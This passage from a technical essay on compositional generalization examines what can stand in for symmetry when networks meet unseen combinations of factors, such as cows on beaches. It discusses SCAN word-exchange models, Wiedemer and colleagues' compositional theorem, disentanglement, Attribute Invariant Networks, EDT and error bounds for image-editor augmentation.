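The theorems on lighting and viewpoint are proved for functions that must work for every conceivable object. Cows and camels are a tiny part of these objects, and no one has to recognise a painted relief that looks like a cow under one lamp and a camel under another. A classifier can also depend on the objects it has learned. Moses and Ullman call this a model-based scheme, and their result doesn't apply to it. The theorems therefore rule out building in a general-purpose invariance without knowing the objects, but they don't determine how well a trained network will do.

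The sources on symmetry discussed here contain no comparable theorem for backgrounds. It is very plausible that no simple formula can move a cow from grass to sand in an image, because the formula would first have to find the cow, but this has not been proved. Whether such a formula exists also depends on what the camera records. If a studio films the cow in front of a plain green screen and stores its outline separately, a known rule can replace the background in every recording, much as rotation becomes a symmetry when a scanner records the whole object. The edited picture would still only approximate a real cow on a beach, because the shadows and reflected light would be wrong.

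A learned image editor could change the ground in ordinary photographs, but the guarantee would then depend on the editor's accuracy. If the editor sometimes alters the animal as well, the equation y(gx) = y(x) fails for those pictures, and the proof does not show how often that happens. The editor also has to place cows on sand convincingly, and its own training data may lack such images too.

There is also no proof that a network trained on cows on grass and camels on sand will classify by background. In the linear model, the outcome depended on the strength of the background signal. At equal strength the model's output favoured neither class, and with a weaker background signal it would have been right. A network might well recognise a cow on a beach because of its architecture, its earlier training on other pictures, or because the shape of a cow is easier to learn than the texture of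 sand. The designer can find out only by testing the network on cows on beaches.

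## What can replace symmetry for semantic factors

No known formula changes a semantic factor in a photograph, so a designer who needs correct answers on held-out combinations has to make a different assumption. Researchers have tried assuming that certain words are interchangeable, that the parts of an input combine by a known rule, that a network will keep factors separate if its design encourages it, and that a second network can edit pictures reliably. The first two assumptions allow proofs similar to the symmetry guarantee, but the other two are supported only by test results.

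### Interchangeable words

Some semantic factors in written language can be changed by a known rule. A sentence is already divided into words, so a program can replace one verb with another without understanding the sentence. *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2020) applied this to SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "walk twice and look left" becomes WALK WALK LTURN LOOK. In one SCAN test, "jump" appears in the training data only as a command by itself, while other verbs appear in many combinations with modifiers such as "twice" and "left". The network then has to translate commands such as "jump twice and look left".

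Let g exchange "walk" and "jump" in commands, and WALK and JUMP in action sequences. If the network f is equivariant to g, then

f("jump twice and look left") = g f("walk twice and look left") = g (WALK WALK LTURN LOOK) = JUMP JUMP LTURN LOOK.

The network is therefore right about the unseen command whenever it is right about the familiar one, which is the same symmetry guarantee applied to words instead of angles.

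Exchanging "jump" and "walk" does not cover every command, because it turns "jump twice and walk left" into "walk twice and jump left", which is also missing from training. A cycle through four verbs, such as jump → walk → look → run → jump, solves this problem. One step along the cycle turns the original command into "walk twice and look left", and for any command with two verbs, at least two of the three possible shifts remove "jump". *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reuses Gordon and colleagues' model and extends its cycle from four verbs to eight, which takes only about 130,000 weights.

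The guarantee assumes that the verbs are perfectly interchangeable. Even SCAN has an exception, because "walk left" means LTURN WALK while "turn left" means only LTURN, so "turn" can't be part of the cycle. Ordinary language has far more exceptions, such as "run a company", where "walk" can't replace "run".

Another SCAN test leaves out the phrase "around right", although "around left" and other uses of "right" are in the training data. Exchanging left and right covers "walk around right", but not "walk around right and run around left", because the exchanged command still contains "around right". *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) addresses this kind of limit with a network that matches each action to an input word, in a way that exchanging words does not affect, and then translates that word equivariantly. Each word can then change separately, so the training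 command "walk around left and run around left" covers "walk around right and run around left". With four verbs and two directions, this training command covers 8 × 8 = 64 commands. If every exchange had to apply to the whole command at once, it would cover only 4 × 2 = 8. The number of commands covered grows exponentially with the number of phrases, but stays constant in earlier equivariant models.

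*Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* adds "up" and "down" to SCAN, so that some test commands require three kinds of exchange at once. Each exchange can be applied or not, which makes it a group of size two and gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Averaging a network over all of them takes eight runs. The paper's method treats each group separately, so the number of runs grows with the sum of the group sizes, multiplied in its general form by the number of groups. By that formula, ten exchanges would take 200 runs instead of 1,024. Ordinary recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, failed badly on the test commands despite excellent results on the training set. The equivariant versions did clearly better, and the paper's method was about as good as full averaging.

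The same paper applied word exchange to the language model GPT-2 to reduce differences in how it writes about social groups. People had to choose which words to exchange. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only slightly on ordinary text, from 23.86 to 24.88 on one test set. Word exchange is therefore possible in a real language model, but the experiment did not test unseen combinations.

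### Commands that no exchange of words produces

SCAN's length test trains on commands with short action sequences and tests on longer ones. Exchanging verbs or directions never changes the number of actions, so the orbit of a short command contains no long ones, and the guarantee does not cover the test set. Exchanging "twice" and "thrice" would change the length, but it requires a matching rule for the output that turns WALK WALK into WALK WALK WALK. For a longer command, a program would have to find out which actions to repeat, which is most of the translation task.

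The same difficulty affects SCAN's MCD tests, which keep individual words about equally common in training and test but make their combinations as different as possible. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) describes an approach without this kind of symmetry that generalised perfectly on both the length and MCD tests, so the difficulty is limited to methods that rely on exchanging words.

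GECA, a data augmentation method that the same paper reviews, automatically finds templates that recur in the training data and fills them with fragments that have appeared in similar contexts. If "she picks up the cup" and "she puts down the cup" both occur, the method can treat "picks up" and "puts down" as interchangeable elsewhere. It assumes that fragments that share some contexts can share others, which is often false. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues tested GECA on commands whose meaning depends on objects in a scene, in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. It succeeded on only one more of the eight test splits than an ordinary baseline.

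### A known rule for combining parts

Some pictures have parts that combine by a known rule, and Wiedemer and colleagues showed when knowing this rule is enough to generalize to combinations not seen in training. In the simplest case the rule is addition, so the brightness of a pixel is the sum of the contributions from two objects. Suppose the first object can have form a or b, the second can have form c or d, and training includes three of the four combinations.

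| | Second object in form c | Second object in form d |
|---|---|---|
| First object in form a | 5 | 9 |
| First object in form b | 7 | ? |

Changing the first object from a to b adds 2, whatever the second object is, so the missing value is 9 + 2 = 11. Every model that adds one contribution from each object and matches the three known values must predict 11, even though the data don't determine how each sum divides between the two objects. A model without the addition rule could match the three known values and predict anything for the fourth.

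The assumed rule has to be correct. If the contributions actually multiply, the missing value is 7 × 9 / 5 = 12.6, and the adding model is wrong even though it fits the three known values perfectly. The known combinations also have to connect the forms. If training included only a with c (5) and b with d (11), the addition rule would determine only the sum of the two missing values, 16. A dataset with only cows on grass and camels on sand has the same problem.

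The general theorem replaces addition with any suitable combination rule C. A picture x has K parts, and

x = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where z_k lists the factor values of part k, such as its position, shape and colour, and φ_k draws that part from its own factor values only. The theorem has the following conditions:

- The model uses the same rule C as the real process, but it can learn its own drawing functions.
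- The functions are smooth enough to have derivatives.
- Every value of each part that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
- For each value of a part, the training pictures that contain it together reveal every element of that part. Training must also include small variations around each picture.
- The model's drawing functions agree with the real ones for at least one training picture.

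If the model then matches the real pictures exactly on the training combinations, it also matches them on every combination of the same part values.

The proof follows the same idea as the table. If only z₁ changes slightly, the chain rule gives

∂x/∂z₁ = (∂C/∂φ₁)(∂φ₁/∂z₁).

The left-hand side can be observed in the training data, and ∂C/∂φ₁ follows from the known rule. If enough training pictures share the same z₁, these equations determine how φ₁ changes. Adding up these changes, starting from the picture on which the two sets of functions agree, gives φ₁ everywhere. If the rule is addition, ∂C/∂φ₁ is the identity, so one picture is enough. For a pixel hidden behind another object, ∂C/∂φ₁ is zero, so the picture provides no information about that element of φ₁. The training set therefore needs several pictures that show different parts of the hidden object.

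Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on the overlapping sprites from the previous section, again giving the networks the true factor values. They compared an ordinary network with a compositional one, which draws each sprite separately and then places the front one over the back one. The scores are R², where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

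| Training pictures | Network | Familiar kinds of combination | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of sprites | Ordinary | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random pairs of sprites | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite always in a standard form | Ordinary | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite always in a standard form | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, but with some sprite positions missing | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |
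| Two sprites that are always very similar | Compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |

With one sprite in a standard form, the ordinary network did worse than a constant guess on all combinations, while the compositional network's performance barely dropped. The front sprite needed two standard forms for the compositional network to meet the theorem's conditions, because otherwise part of the back sprite would always be hidden. The last two rows violate conditions of the theorem. When some positions of a sprite were missing from training, the errors appeared at exactly those held-out values. When the sprites were always similar, they overlapped so much that parts of the back sprite never appeared.

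The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A version of the network that also learned each pixel's transparency violated the fourth condition and still scored 0.979 on all combinations.

### Why photographs rarely have such a rule

The theorem requires each part to look the same whatever the other parts are. Layers in a drawing program and subtitles on a film satisfy this, and Wiedemer and colleagues mention the instruments in a piece of music, whose sounds approximately add. A cow in a meadow doesn't, because the shadows and reflected light depend on both the animal and the ground. A rule for pasting the cow over a background ignores these interactions. Including them in C would require a model of light and shape, and the network would need those properties of every object.

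The experiments also gave the network the factor values of every training picture, which photo collections usually lack. Wiedemer and colleagues describe learning without these values as a harder problem because a network can represent the same pictures with different factors. Their theorem also assumes a perfect fit to the training data and gives no bound for a model that fits only approximately. They point out that the combination rule for language is unknown in advance.

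The theorem also concerns networks that draw pictures from factor values, whereas a classifier has to infer factor values from a picture. One could search for the factor values whose drawing best matches the picture, but hidden objects can again make the answer ambiguous.

### Separate inputs that later layers mix

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, tested whether keeping the factors separate inside a network is enough for it to discover an unknown rule. In their simple test case, the network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a small bright spot at that position on a dark square. The training positions surround a central region that is left out. Every x and y value in that region also occurs in training, paired with other values, so only the combinations are new.

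The network received perfectly separated factors, with some input units carrying only x and others only y. The codes tested included a single number per coordinate, one unit per possible value, and a small bump of activity centred on the value. The CNN failed in the missing region with every code, and fully connected networks gave similar results. The CNN often drew several spots or other artefacts instead of one spot in the right place.

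Liang and colleagues found that the picture generated for an unseen position was approximately a superposition of training pictures that shared one of its two coordinates, so its spots lined up with the correct x or the correct y. An idealised example shows why this fails. If training covers every position in a 5 × 5 grid except the centre, (3, 3), four training pictures have x = 3 and four have y = 3. Their average is a faint cross, with ⅛ of a spot's full brightness at each of eight positions and nothing at the centre, where the only spot should be.

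Drawing the spot correctly requires both coordinates to match, so the rule is "and". The brightness of a round Gaussian spot at a pixel (p, q) is in fact a product,

exp(−(p − x)²/2s²) × exp(−(q − y)²/2s²),

where s sets the size of the spot. The network behaved as if the rule were "or", treating two positions as similar if they shared x or y. Both rules fit the training data, because a network that has memorised the training pictures can draw each of them correctly.

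Measurements inside the CNN showed that the separation between x and y shrank from layer to layer. Later layers combine everything they receive, and nothing in training rewards them for keeping the two coordinates apart. This agrees with Tonnaer's finding that the decoder often fails before the encoder does. Semantic factors may be even harder to keep separate, since the type of an object affects a picture in a much more complex way than the position of a spot does.

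Liang and colleagues report that networks did learn to combine the coordinates when either a specially chosen training set or the network's design together with a training penalty forced the factors to stay separate all the way to the pixels. The design in effect supplies part of the combination rule, as in Wiedemer and colleagues' compositional network. A designer can write down that rule for the spot, but applying the same remedy to a cow on a beach would require a way to separate the animal from its surroundings in the pixels.

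### A separate first layer for each attribute

A classifier doesn't have to generate pictures, so it may be enough for it to ignore the factors irrelevant to each question. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) first measured how well existing networks do this. They trained more than 5,000 models on six collections of mostly computer-generated pictures with known factors. The networks had to name several attributes at once, such as size, shape and colour.

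The test is harder when a test picture shares fewer attribute values with the closest training picture. Suppose the test picture shows a small blue cube. In an easy version, training includes small blue spheres, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so every pair of the test picture's attributes appears in training. In the strictest version, some test pictures share only one attribute value with any training picture. Training then includes small things, blue things and cubes, but no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue things. A network that has learned "blue cube" as one unit can still pass the easy version, but it fails the strict one.

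Nearly all the networks were perfect on familiar combinations, but none could handle attribute values absent from training. On two of the six datasets, most networks were almost perfect on the easier held-out combinations but struggled with the strictest ones. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not help. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch.

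Using an entirely separate network for each attribute gave the best results, averaging 21.38 points higher than ConvNeXt, the best ordinary architecture. But with three to six attributes, the extra weights amount to 300% to 600% of the original network.

Camposampiero and colleagues' Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) keep most of the network shared. For each attribute, the calculation has three stages:

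1. A first layer that belongs only to this attribute processes the picture.
2. The main network, which all attributes share, processes the result. It runs separately for each attribute.
3. A small final layer gives the answer for this attribute.

The attributes share the large middle stage, so the extra weights are only 6.4% to 16% of the original. However, the shared network still has to run once per attribute, so sharing saves less computation than weights.

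The three network types in the table are all based on ResNet-18, a standard CNN. Each figure is the percentage of the strictest test's pictures for which the network named every attribute correctly.

| Dataset | One shared network | AIN | One network per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.59 | 54.02 | 70.76 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.30 | 66.23 | 76.12 |
| Cars3D | 33.90 | 43.90 | 46.70 |
| CLEVR | 24.68 | 54.30 | 53.98 |

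Across all six datasets, AINs scored 23.43 points higher than the shared network on average, but they still got from a third to more than half of the answers wrong on the datasets in the table. The scoring is strict, since a network that names each of five attributes correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. But the same kinds of network are nearly perfect on familiar combinations under the same scoring. Separate networks also failed on a quarter to a half of the pictures, so removing the remaining sharing would not close the gap.

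The proof by Camposampiero and colleagues is weaker than the name "attribute invariant" suggests. They define invariance as it is defined for symmetries, so the answer for shape should stay the same under any transformation of colour. They prove only that the colour error never adjusts the first layer for shape. Training on the colour task therefore cannot put colour information into that layer, but training on the shape task can. In a training set of red squares and blue circles, a first layer that detects red predicts shape very well, so training on the shape error will favour it. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither their design nor fully separate networks guarantee independence between attributes.

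The method also needs a label for every attribute in each training picture. Camposampiero and colleagues leave real photographs, where the factors may be noisy or unknown, for future work.

### Learning the missing transformations

A network can also learn a transformation that the designer can't write down. In *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) use "combination shift" to mean a test that contains only held-out combinations of factor values. Their method, EDT, trains one network for each change of a factor value, such as red to blue, and uses these networks to create pictures of the missing combinations.

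Zhang and colleagues start from the algebra of the labels, which is known even when the corresponding change in pixels is not. They require the changes of a factor to form a monoid, a set in which any two changes can be combined into another and one change does nothing. Unlike in a group, the changes need not be reversible. Their example is size, where a group would require some change to turn the largest object into the smallest.

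Different factors can be changed independently, so changing both colour and digit is the same as changing one and then the other, in either order. If each factor has as many changes as values, 5 colours and 10 digits give 50 combined changes, but a model needs to learn at most 5 + 10 = 15 separate ones. For factors such as position, one network that moves an object by a single step may be enough, because applying it repeatedly produces larger moves.

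Suppose the training data contain every digit in red and zeros in all five colours. EDT can learn the change from red to blue by comparing red zeros with blue zeros, and the change from 0 to 7 by comparing red zeros with red sevens. There are then two ways to produce a blue seven:

- Start from a red seven and change its colour. The network for this change has seen only zeros.
- Start from a blue zero and change the digit. The network for this change has seen only red pictures.

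Training penalises any difference between the results, which gives the networks some guidance on combinations missing from the data. A second penalty makes repeated changes consistent, so that five steps of one unit have the same effect as one step of five units. Training also pushes the classifier to keep its digit answer the same when the colour changes and to update it when the digit changes.

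If the learned changes were exact and the classifier respected them on every picture, its answers on the old combinations would determine its answers on the new ones, as in the symmetry proof. In practice both conditions hold only approximately. Zhang and colleagues note this gap between practice and their algebra, which deals only with exact equality. Their theory does not bound the resulting error.

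To learn a change of background directly, EDT also needs training examples that differ only in the background, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. If the training set has only cows on grass and camels on sand, the background and the animal always change together, so the data don't show which differences belong to which factor. The two diagonal entries in the addition example were not enough for the same reason.

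### Coloured digits and moving shapes

Zhang and colleagues tested EDT on MNIST digits in five colours, and no combination of digit and colour appeared in both training and test. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. DANN trains a network to remove colour information from its features, and MixStyle mixes the visual styles of training pictures.

| Method | Red digits and zeros of all colours (14 of 50 combinations) | Three digits per colour (15 of 50) | Random half of the combinations | Random 90% |
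|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.74 | 47.09 | 91.13 | 98.61 |
| DANN | 82.33 | 45.02 | 91.76 | 98.54 |
| MixStyle | 97.10 | 95.73 | 95.25 | 98.13 |
| EDT | 97.58 | 98.13 | 96.70 | 98.21 |

The methods differed most when training included few combinations. In the first column, DANN was the best of four methods that try to make features independent of colour, but its accuracy varied widely between runs. In the second column, it did no better than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that invariance is only half of what the problem requires, since the network should also respond to the changes that matter.

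This test is fairly easy. The digits were originally greyscale, so a network that converted each picture to greyscale and evened out the brightness could ignore colour without learning anything. MixStyle was designed for changes of style, which explains why it came so close to EDT.

A harder test used dSprites, which has three shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. Zhang and colleagues had models predict one factor at a time while the others could change. Ordinary training misclassified the shape in 60.84% of test pictures, compared with about 67% for guessing, and MixStyle did no better, at 59.92%. EDT misclassified 14.36% without its two consistency penalties and 4.55% with them. The penalties also more than halved the error in predicting size. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the algebra itself helps, because the two versions of EDT learned from the same data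 and differed only in the penalties. But the pictures are simple white shapes on black, and the factors of every training picture were known.

### Edits from an image generator

A designer could use an image model to replace the backgrounds of animal photographs, then train the classifier on the edited photographs with their original labels. This is augmentation with an approximate transformation, since the image model may also alter the animal.

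Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CycleGAN, an older type of image translator. It trains two networks together, one for each direction of a change, and requires that a picture passed through both comes back unchanged. They used it to turn red floors orange in 3D Shapes, a collection of simple rendered rooms with one object each. The floors changed as intended and the pictures returned almost perfectly to their originals, but the colours of the walls and objects had changed too. The round-trip requirement doesn't prevent this, because the second network can undo unwanted changes along with the intended one. For example, the first network could turn a blue wall green and the second could turn it blue again. A wall-colour classifier trained on the first network's output would then learn from green walls labelled "blue".

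EDT's consistency penalties prevented these side effects in the same test. Image editors are much better now, so CycleGAN's mistakes are weak evidence of how often current editors make similar ones. But the return trip still can't detect any side effect that the reverse edit removes.

A designer can put a limit on the damage. Let e(x) be the edited version of a picture x, and f the classifier. The classifier can be wrong about an edited picture only if it was wrong about the original, if its answer changed, or if the edit changed the correct label. Therefore

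error on edited pictures ≤ error on originals + P(f(e(x)) ≠ f(x)) + P(y(e(x)) ≠ y(x)).

An exact symmetry makes the last two terms zero, which restores the original guarantee. With an editor, the designer can measure the second term by running the classifier on each picture before and after editing, and estimate the third by having people check a sample of the edits. If the three terms are 4%, 2% and 3%, the error on edited pictures is at most 9%.

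The bound covers edited pictures, but the classifier will be used on real ones. The extra error on real pictures is at most δ, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two kinds of picture. δ is directly related to accuracy in Lawrence and colleagues' detection test. If the best possible detector can tell edited pictures of cows on beaches from real ones with accuracy a, on equal numbers of each, then δ = 2a − 1. If a trained detector is right 60% of the time, δ is at least 0.2, which raises the limit on the error from 9% to at least 29%. δ could be larger because the trained detector may fall short of the best possible one.

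Measuring δ requires real photographs of cows on beaches, the combination missing from the training data. A few hundred may be too few to train on, but they are enough to measure the classifier's error on that combination directly, regardless of the editor's quality.
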